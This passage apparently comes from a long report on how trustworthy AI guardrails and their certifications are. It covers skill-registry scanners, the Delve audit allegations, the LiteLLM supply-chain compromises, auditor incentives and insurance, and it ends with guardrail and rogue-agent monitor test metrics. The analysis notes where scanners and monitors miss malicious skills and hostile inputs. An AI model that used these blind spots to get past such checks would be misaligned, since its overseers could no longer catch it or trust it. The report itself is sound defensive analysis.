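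In July 2024, about 17% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. About 90% of all projects with these campaigns have since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. He et al. infer from the missing projects' names that most were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among the remaining projects they examined, AI projects were the largest group after spam.

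Few of the projects seem to have reached many developers. Only 229 had packages in the software registries, and most of those had no other package depending on them. A guardrail with thousands of stars but no visible users therefore deserves some suspicion.

### Verified publishers

"Verified" can refer to the publisher's identity, to a review of the tool, or to both. Anthropic's checkmark on connectors reflects a review. In the marketplace for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the badge means only that the publisher controls a web domain, which it proves by adding a line to the domain's settings.

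For *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024), Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues collected 52,880 extensions for this editor in 2023 and found that 7% of those flagged for harmful content had the badge. That figure alone doesn't show whether the badge is useful. If 14% of harmless extensions had it, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and if 3.5% did, the ratio would be 0.5. A verified domain makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but attackers can register their own domains.

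Microsoft also scans every submission for viruses, but Edirimannage and colleagues found 26 published extensions that at least four antivirus engines flagged as malicious. Similarly, *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) reports that hundreds of browser extensions that clearly broke the rules of Google's Chrome Web Store were still available there. This finding concerns the store's basic review, so it doesn't show whether extensions with the "Featured" badge are safer.

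### Scan results on agent skills

A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a task. The company with the email agent might install one for reading invoices. Marketplaces such as ClawHub and Skills.sh show the results of automated scans beside each skill.

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain what the ClawHub registry's labels mean. They work for the foundation behind the registry and for NVIDIA, which makes one of its scanners. A language model reads the scanners' results and information about a skill's origin, then labels the skill "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious". "Suspicious" means users should review the skill before trusting it, and is not an accusation against the publisher. "Clean" doesn't mean low risk. One clean skill copies a user's meeting notes using the user's own login session. The registry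 accepts this because the behavior is openly disclosed in the skill.

Of 67,453 skills, 62% were rated clean, 38% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one and 468 by all three. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, static analysis searches for risky patterns in text and code, and SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests.

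If we take the registry's labels as correct for the moment, Koc and colleagues' figures give a likelihood ratio for the *absence* of a flag:

| Scanner | Clean skills without a flag | Suspicious | Malicious | Ratio, clean to suspicious | Ratio, clean to malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 96% | 87% | 27% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Static analysis | 97% | 88% | 87% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| SkillSpector | 67% | 25% | 93% | 2.7 | 0.7 |

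A pass from SkillSpector is some evidence that a skill doesn't ask for too much access, but no evidence that it is free of malware. VirusTotal is better at detecting malware than excessive access. The real ratios could be quite different, because the scanners' results helped determine the dataset's labels, which no human checked. Skills "without a flag" also include those for which a scanner gave no result.

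Some of the disagreement could come from wording, since one scanner may report a "credential risk" where another reports "data exposure". Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, translated the reports of four scanners on 386 skills into common categories. Even then, 80% of the findings appeared in only one scanner's reports. One skill for sending voice messages included an access token, which works like a password, in a command. Snyk's scanner blocked the skill for this. The other three passed it, although one of them, SkillSpector, reported that it lacked some user warnings.

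Many flags are probably false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 31% of the skills, but all five flagged only 33 skills. Popularity made little difference, with flags on 21% of skills from projects with more than 1,000 stars and 19% of skills overall. A language model then compared 2,887 flagged cases with the projects the skills came from, and only 15 still looked suspicious. That count may be too low, because an attacker could write a harmless-looking project to go with a harmful skill. But a company that accepted only skills that passed all five scanners would reject nearly a third of the skills, most of them probably harmless.

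*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 that hid their purpose behind useful functions, but it flagged none of 2,512 skills from Skills.sh. Because malicious skills are rare, a label can be right nearly all the time and still be useless. By the registry's own count, labeling every skill on ClawHub "not malicious" would be correct 99.7% of the time.

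A scan result can also become outdated if the code changes after the scan. Skills.sh links to projects on GitHub instead of keeping its own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 121 skills on Skills.sh and a similar marketplace depended on seven abandoned projects. An attacker could have registered the former owners' account names and replaced the code.

### Tested behaviour

None of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes what a skill does when an agent runs it. Koc and colleagues consider running skills in a sandbox the most accurate method, but expensive for a whole registry. Sandbox results would also depend on the agent's settings. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most of 473 popular skills carried out a malicious action under at least one configuration. These studies cover skills and did not assess the grades given to servers for the Model Context Protocol,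 a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

Even a sandbox test may not measure whether a safeguard works. If the company installs its invoice filter as a skill, the scanners check for harm that the filter itself might do, so a filter that lets every hostile invoice through could pass every scan.

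## What did the Delve and LiteLLM affair show about audits?

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between applications and AI models. The company with the email agent could use it to reach more than 100 models in one format, run guardrails and control the agent's access to tools. The gateway also stores the company's keys for each model provider. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that an attacker who breaks into this single server can therefore take all the keys. In March 2026 LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. LiteLLM had obtained both through Delve, a compliance start-up.

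That month an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking its customers' compliance, and attackers put credential-stealing code into two LiteLLM releases. LiteLLM then left Delve, obtained a new SOC 2 report and was compromised again six weeks later. Unlike most of the evidence so far, this case involves a product that companies place around AI agents, but both attacks exploited ordinary weaknesses in how a company builds and releases software.

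### The allegations and the denial

Delve sold software that prepares companies for audits. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. DeepDelver also alleged that the auditors were "certification mills" that signed what they received. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo.

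Delve denied this on 20 March. It said that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Delve also called its templates "starting points only" and said that reports naturally overlap when clients adopt the same standard controls. On 24 March, Delve offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests.

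The matching text is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same sentence can be true in two reports if both companies have the same control and the auditor finds no problem with either. A shared typo points to a shared template, which Delve admits using. The claim that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions is much more serious. Delve's main answer doesn't refute it, because an independent auditor could sign a report that someone else wrote. The auditors' working papers could settle the matter, since they should show which records each auditor inspected and when.

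Oliver writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the affair is a brazen example of assurance fraud if the allegations hold up, but had not verified them. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, later "parted ways" with the company, according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, but that does not establish fraud.

Accountants were already worried about this part of the market. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published shortly before the allegations, describes dozens of tool vendors, some of which promise SOC 2 "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Software can collect evidence faster than people can, but a type 2 report covers months of operation, so nobody can honestly produce one in hours unless the company already has months of records.

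### From a security scanner to a malicious release

The first compromise began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* dates the attack on Trivy to 19 March and attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically whenever it built its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give LiteLLM's understanding of what happened next:

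1. LiteLLM had not fixed the version of Trivy it used, so its build system ran a compromised one.
2. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read them.
3. The attackers used the stolen passwords to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, the Python registry, on 24 March.

The attackers never had to change LiteLLM's public source code, so someone who reviewed every change to it would have seen nothing wrong. The malicious versions searched the user's machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026) gives upload and quarantine times three hours apart. The malware was discovered partly by luck, when a bug in it crashed a user's computer and the user investigated.

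The number of victims is uncertain. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes the same organisations, and 434,000 software pipelines, as "impacted". "Exposed" is the safer word, because stolen credentials do no further damage if their owner changes them before anyone uses them.

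In the week of the attack, running the Trivy scan did LiteLLM far more harm than skipping it would have, even though regular scanning is a sensible control that an auditor would normally count in a company's favour.

### A new report and a second compromise

On 25 March, TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) noted that LiteLLM's website still displayed both marks. Within a week, LiteLLM dropped Delve. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would recertify with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors. The new SOC 2 type 2 report was ready on 8 September. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* states that an independent auditor validated the report, but doesn't give the report's scope or the period it covers.

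When the SOC 2 report came out, the flaw behind the next attack had existed for 104 days. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the flaw to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

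On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the internal tool. There they found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, which gave them control of all its code. They then stole tokens from two engineers. On 21 October they pointed the release system at their own malicious code, started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Until that week, a release had needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. To allow more frequent releases, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the stricter rule anyway with the owner's token. The attacker had already used that token to switch off another set of restrictions after failing to get a change approved.

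Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so the number of affected companies is probably much smaller. Somebody was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the release, but no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

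### False reports and narrow reports

It is tempting to connect the two stories and conclude that LiteLLM fell victim to the first attack because its audit was fake. But DeepDelver's allegations are about Delve's business in general, and they don't establish that nobody tested LiteLLM's controls. There are at least three ways in which LiteLLM could have had a SOC 2 report and a weak release system in March:

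- The report was false, because the auditor never did the tests it described.
- The auditor tested LiteLLM's hosted service properly, but the scope left out the system that publishes its free package.
- The release system was in scope, but the listed controls didn't deal with this weakness or the auditor's sample missed it.

The second explanation is quite plausible. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected in March, so an audit limited to that service could have been entirely accurate. Users of the free package would also have had difficulty finding out what the audit covered. TechInformed found that LiteLLM advertised its marks on a public page but offered the reports only to enterprise customers, on request.

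A buyer can guard against a narrow audit scope by reading the report, or by not relying on it if the vendor won't share it. Reading helps much less against a false report, which can describe an excellent scope and a full set of tests.

### What a careful auditor could have found

SOC 2's criteria cover access to systems, changes to software and risks from suppliers, so all the weaknesses these attacks exploited are at least within its subject matter. The last column of this table is a judgement that assumes the auditor is honest and the audit covers the release system.

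| Weakness | Attack | Would the audit have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release passwords readable by every build step | March | Probably, if the auditor examined who and what could use them |
| No fixed version of Trivy | March | Only if LiteLLM had listed fixed versions as a control |
| Exposed master key never revoked | October | Perhaps, if the period included late May and the auditor checked this key |
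| Owner's token stored in an experimental tool | October | Unlikely, because a company could easily leave such a tool out of scope |
| Release approval relaxed | October | No, because it happened after the report came out |

The first row is the best argument for a proper audit. If LiteLLM had moved the release passwords out of the shared environment, the compromised scanner could still have run but couldn't have stolen them. An auditor could have recommended this without foreseeing an attack on Trivy.

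The master key is a harder case. Suppose LiteLLM had dealt with 40 exposed keys during the audit period and forgotten to revoke one. An auditor who checked ten at random would have had a 25% chance of picking the forgotten key, while an engineer who tried all 40 would have found it.

October's attack also shows how a control can appear to work when it has failed. An auditor who later sampled the malicious release would find that one authorised account had started it and another had approved it, as the rule required. LiteLLM had also begun signing its container images after March so that users could check where they came from, but it acknowledges that its own release system built and signed the malicious version in October. The signature was therefore genuine and correctly identified the source, but it was no evidence that the release was safe.

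Other examinations found problems that a SOC 2 auditor would probably not have looked for. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), published the day after the new report came out, describes two flaws that Wiz found in LiteLLM's code with the help of an AI coding agent. One let strangers open a session with the part of the gateway that connects agents to tools. The other let a logged-in user take over the server through the feature for writing custom guardrails. In November the security firm Trail of Bits finished its own review of the code, and LiteLLM then announced several weeks of security fixes.

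### The customer's own settings

LiteLLM's certifications were the same for every user, but some users were safe from both attacks because of how they had installed it. In March, the official container image (a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs) was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. In October, the image was malicious. The Korean post lists the image labelled "latest" as affected, so a company that started this image during the two and a half hours before LiteLLM removed it would have run the malware, while a company that had chosen a specific earlier version would not have.

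If the company with the email agent installs the official image and pins it to one version, it avoids both attacks but has to install security updates deliberately. If it had used "latest" instead, it could have lost the keys to its model accounts in October, and possibly the keys to its payment system if the same machine could reach them.

Shriki's scan also found that 9.6% of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login. Strangers could use these gateways without any malicious release. An auditor of LiteLLM would not have examined these customers' settings.

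### Limits of a single case

Another Delve customer, the start-up Context AI, also had a security incident in 2026. Two incidents are weak evidence of a pattern. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests that the allegations could affect hundreds of companies. If Delve had 500 customers and 2% of such companies had a serious incident each year, we would expect ten incidents a year. Reporters were also looking for Delve's name after March, which probably made incidents at its customers more likely to be reported.

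The October compromise is equally weak evidence against the new auditor, or against SOC 2 in general. Suppose genuine certification halves a vendor's yearly chance of a compromise, from 4% to 2%. Then 1,000 certified vendors would still have about 20 compromises a year, any of which could make certification look useless. LiteLLM is also an unusually attractive target, because so many companies store valuable keys in it.

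In 2026, the AICPA responded to concerns about SOC 2 quality with guidance for peer reviewers, accountants who check other firms' audit work, and with proposed changes to the criteria. Peer review is the more direct remedy for false reports, if reviewers compare the reports with the underlying test records. New criteria might lead honest auditors to examine release systems more closely, but they wouldn't stop an auditor from signing without testing.

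The attack on Trivy offers a better way to study whether audits help, because it exposed many companies to the same malicious scanner at about the same time. Researchers could identify the companies that ran it and compare how many with and without a SOC 2 report lost their release passwords. They would need to allow for company size and check what each report covered.

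## Why might a certifier pass a weak safeguard?

The vendor of the email agent's filter normally chooses and pays the firm that certifies it. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the bond market, where a bond's issuer pays for its credit rating. The evidence on how it affects certifiers comes from pollution audits, credit ratings and insurance, so applying it to AI safeguards requires some care.

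### What each party gains

The vendor needs certification to sell its product. If large customers refuse to buy a filter without a SOC 2 report, the vendor loses sales this quarter when the report is late, but a weak filter may not lose it any money for years. Journal of Accountancy notes that many companies seek a report mainly because a contract requires one. Such a company has reason to prefer an auditor who is quick, cheap and unlikely to find many problems.

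An auditor wants the client back next year and may also depend on whoever referred the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about deals with companies that sell compliance software. Such a company might supply most of an auditor's clients, set audit deadlines, or sell the audit in a bundle at a price it chooses. An auditor who fails too many of these clients could lose the referrals as well as the repeat business.

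A manager who buys a filter will have to explain the choice if an attack succeeds. A certificate is a good defence, even if the filter was poor. A better filter from an uncertified vendor would leave the manager more open to blame. Buyers in this position have little reason to pay extra for a strict audit, or to read its report.

A software foundation benefits when its projects are adopted, and some of the member companies that fund it have built products on the projects that apply to graduate. But a disaster in a graduated project would embarrass the foundation, and it is an open question whether its interest in adoption affects its decisions.

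### When leniency pays

A certifier who cares only about money will pass a weak client when

fee + future business > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose the filter's vendor will go to a more lenient certifier if it expects to fail. The current certifier stands to earn $15,000 from this audit and $45,000 from later ones. Exposure would cost it $1 million in lawsuits and lost clients, but the chance is assumed to be 2%, because somebody must notice that the filter is weak and then trace the certificate to a careless audit.

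| Situation | Gain from passing | Expected cost | Does passing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $60,000 | 2% × $1m = $20,000 | Yes |
| Fee doubles | $75,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 10% | $60,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Exposure costs $5m | $60,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Exposure costs $5m, but the certifier has only $1.5m | $60,000 | 2% × $1.5m = $30,000 | Yes |
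| An outside body assigns the certifier and pays a fixed fee | $0 | $20,000 | No |

With the original costs, a certifier does better by being honest only if the chance of exposure exceeds 6%. A higher fee makes leniency more attractive unless something else also changes.

The model leaves out certifiers who sincerely misjudge. If five honest certifiers each had a 20% chance of passing a weak filter by mistake, a vendor that could try all five and keep quiet about the failures would have a 67% chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.8^5). Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper on credit ratings, point out that buyers of ratings need not reveal them, which always distorts the information investors see.

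### Marks that weak vendors can afford

Even a strict certifier can issue an uninformative mark if weak vendors can get it as easily and cheaply as strong ones. In what economists call signalling, a mark separates strong vendors from weak ones only if it is harder or more expensive for the weak ones to get.

A refund promise can work as a signal. Say a vendor offers to repay customers $20,000 for every forged invoice that gets past its filter and leads to a payment. With the filter that misses tailored attacks, the company with the email agent should expect 1.6 false payments a year, so the promise would cost that vendor $32,000. A stronger filter that allows 0.2 false payments would cost its vendor $4,000. If the promise lets either vendor charge $10,000 a year more, only the stronger one gains by making it. A SOC 2 report that costs both vendors $50,000 does nothing to separate them. (The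 promise has a drawback of its own, since a customer who expects a refund has less reason to check payments.)

Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its meaning once people treat it as a target. For example, a certificate might require filters to stop 95% of a published list of 500 attacks. At first, perhaps only well-designed filters would pass. Then vendors would add all 500 attacks to their blocklists, and every filter would score 100% while reworded attacks got through as before. The certifier could write new attacks for each round and keep them secret, but that costs more than reusing a list, and buyers who only want a certificate for their records won't pay the difference.

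### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest experiment on issuer-pays, which changed the rules for half of an audit market in the Indian state of Gujarat and left the other half alone. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

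The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these private audits. For a randomly chosen half, the rules changed in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

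Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. For dust, auditors under the old rules put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but repeat measurements found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors were writing their reports to meet the limit, much as Goodhart's law would suggest.

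Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that hired them, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less secure. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the figure to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and Duflo and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because the regulator punished those plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where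 a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

More inspection seems to have less effect when it carries no consequences. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives early results from a separate trial that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

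Because the four changes to the audits came as a package, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also caution that auditors might eventually collude with the people who check them.

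Repeat checks would be harder to run for guardrails. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe should get similar readings, but two honest testers using different attacks can reach very different figures for the same filter, so they would first have to agree on how to choose the attacks. Plants in Gujarat also had to be audited, whereas a filter vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can seek a different certification.

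### Reputation and repeated scrutiny

Certifiers can reply that their reputation is the main thing they sell. In the model, reputation raises the cost of exposure. If a certifier has careful clients worth $10 million, all of whom would leave after a scandal, passing one weak filter has an expected cost of $200,000, so the certifier would refuse the $60,000.

Credit rating agencies used the same argument, that concern for reputation keeps a rater honest, to defend their conduct before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested the argument in a formal model. In the model, reputation kept an agency honest only if enough of its income came from sources other than rating complex products. Once those products dominated its income, an agency with a good enough reputation always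 inflated its ratings.

A certifier that would never pass a single weak client may find it worthwhile to pass hundreds, because it can lose its reputation only once. If the certifier with $10 million to lose passes 200 weak filters instead of one, it gains $12 million. The chance of at least one exposure rises to 98%, but the expected loss is only $9.8 million. High-volume certifiers, like the "certification mills" in the allegations about Delve, therefore deserve particular attention.

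Evidence from the ratings market fits this account without proving it. Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top AAA rating rose over eight years, other things being equal. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency that rated the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Cole and Cooley blame regulators' excessive reliance on ratings more than the way agencies are paid. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound. The two explanations are compatible, because a bank that needs a rating to satisfy a rule, like a manager who needs a certificate for the file, doesn't have much reason to punish a lenient rater or certifier.

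Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that auditors in Gujarat who were known for accuracy could charge more. But many of the auditors the regulator considered most reputable told the researchers that they had reduced or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

SOC 2 auditors also share a reputation, so if one firm issues poor reports, buyers may trust all SOC 2 reports less. The careless firm bears only part of that harm. Journal of Accountancy quotes an accountant who worries that people post the one bad report on social media even if there are 100 good ones.

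Repeated scrutiny is probably more likely to restrain certifiers of guardrails than certifiers of most other audited products. A customer can't rerun a SOC 2 audit, but outsiders can test a filter and publish the results. If independent testers did this regularly, the chance of exposing a careless certifier could rise well above the 6% at which leniency stops being worthwhile. For SOC 2, the nearest equivalent is peer review. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA staff planned to start contacting reviewers early in each peer review of a firm that issues SOC 2 reports, beginning in June 2026.

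### Assigned auditors, public oversight and liability

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI version of Gujarat's central pool, in which a fund run by an independent non-profit would select and pay the assessors. Vendors could no longer shop around for assessors, but the fund's managers could come under pressure instead, especially if AI companies are its main donors. An assigned assessor also has to learn an unfamiliar system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where that takes a lot of work.

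Another option is for the government to license certifiers and remove the lenient ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, objects to this model in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He argues that to catch lenient verifiers, the government would need the same expertise it lacked when it chose to rely on them.

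A regulator may be able to oversee auditors without redoing every audit. Checking one reading in five takes less work than taking them all, and Gujarat's regulator could use engineering colleges to do the checks. Liu also found that companies had fewer data breaches once a regulator inspected their auditors, which suggests that this kind of oversight can work. Still, licensing alone is weak, since Gujarat's auditors falsified readings even though they could lose their licences.

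Legal liability makes it more expensive for a certifier to be caught passing a weak safeguard. Claims against auditors are "relatively infrequent but exceptionally expensive", according to Journal of Accountancy, so the threat is real for a large firm. It is much weaker for a small certifier that would go bankrupt before paying the full damages. Auditors can also respond to liability by promising less instead of testing more, for instance by narrowing the scope of the audit.

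Some proposals would reduce liability instead. California's failed bill SB 813 would have protected developers from certain lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private body. Weil fears that such protection would lead developers to do only what qualifies them for it, even where other measures would reduce risk more cheaply.

### Insurers as judges of safety

Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance and let insurers do the verifying. An insurer pays for the resulting harm if it underestimates a developer's risk, and loses the customer to a rival if it overestimates it. The insurer also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after signing the contract, and it can make continued cover depend on repairs. Under this proposal, nobody needs to trace a failure to a careless audit, because the insurer pays whether or not the audit was careless.

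Insurers have funded safety testing before. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous. American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people a fault would hurt are mostly the buyers. AI differs because it can also harm people who never chose to use it.

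Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, an effect known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) therefore asks whether insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance start-up, but AIUC did not fund the research. Trout finds that insurers have the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. They have less potential with product accidents and small risks, because companies' own customers already press them to prevent those.

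Critics point to cyber insurance, which people once expected to improve company security in much the same way. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives three reasons why it mostly didn't.

**Insurers set prices by average risk.** Most cyber insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, after a questionnaire that can't show whether a control works. Suppose 100 companies use email agents, half with the weaker filter (an expected loss of $32,000 a year per company) and half with the stronger one ($4,000). An insurer that charges everyone $20,000 makes a profit, and customers save nothing on insurance by switching to the stronger filter. A rival that could test each company for $5,000 could offer the safer ones insurance for $10,000 and win them all as customers. If a test costs $20,000, no rival can do this profitably.

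So the objection depends on the price of testing. Insurers could share the cost of testing a popular filter, but they would still need to check how each customer had set it up. Some may prefer not to check, because an insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it can face claims itself, as a writer with experience at a cyber insurer explains in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

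**Insurers lack claims data.** Companies hide incidents, and attackers change their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised cyber insurers. The Institute for Law & AI has also published an argument that there are too few AI incidents for insurers to build reliable models. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to provide coverage. This shows that insurers can set prices without data, but not that they will charge safer customers less. Cyber insurers were able to set prices, but mostly failed to make them lower for safer customers.

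The shortage of data matters less for frequent losses. In the first year, an insurer with 50 customers on each of the two filters should see about 80 false payments with one filter and 10 with the other. It would learn very little in that time about a data theft that happens to one customer in a thousand.

**Insurers exclude large losses.** Many companies rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not that many simultaneous claims. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that standard forms excluding AI risks took effect in January 2026. However, Google has arranged AI cover with three insurers for its cloud customers.

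Weil concedes much of this point. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and leave the extreme risks partly to public oversight. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents and a government backstop for catastrophic losses. These would address the second and third objections, but not the first.

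Supporters of insurance also disagree about competition. Weil expects competition to make prices accurate. Trout notes that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, and would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers it covers. The history of cyber insurance supports Trout's view. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers competing in a fast-growing market to skip expensive inspections, as Gujarat's auditors did.

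Insurers are therefore likely to be better judges of common, moderate losses, such as false payments, than of rare or linked ones. The company with the email agent can check whether its insurer has made such a judgement by asking how much a stronger filter would lower the premium. If it wouldn't lower the premium at all, the insurer's willingness to cover the company is no evidence that the present filter works.

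## Do guardrail test results hold up in deployed agents?

Since 2025, researchers and vendors have published many tests that send guardrails a mix of attacks and ordinary messages and count the mistakes. These tests provide direct evidence about AI safeguards, but most were run outside a working agent, with results that depend on which attacks the tester chose.

### How to score a guardrail

A guardrail's detection rate is the share of attacks it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A test inside an agent should also measure task success, the share of ordinary work the agent still completes, because a guardrail can catch every attack by blocking everything.

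Guardrails that catch more attacks usually raise more false alarms too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier's quick first stage missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second check of the actions flagged by the first stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a needless interruption.

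Because attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose the company with the email agent receives 40,000 ordinary emails a year as well as its 40 hostile ones. Its filter flags 36 of the hostile emails and 400 (1%) of the ordinary ones, so only 8% of the 436 alerts are real. The employee who checks them will release about 11 harmless emails for every attack they catch, and may soon start releasing attacks too. If the filter flagged 0.1% of ordinary emails instead, 47% of the alerts would be real.

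*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch for rogue agents, includes a similar calculation. If a monitor had a 95.4% detection rate and a 5.6% false-alarm rate, and 8.1% of cases were rogue, 60% of its alerts would be correct. At the email agent's rate of one attack in 1,000, less than 2% would be correct.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 200 actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 55%. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually causes only a retry, because the agent looks for another way to proceed.

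### Unfamiliar attacks

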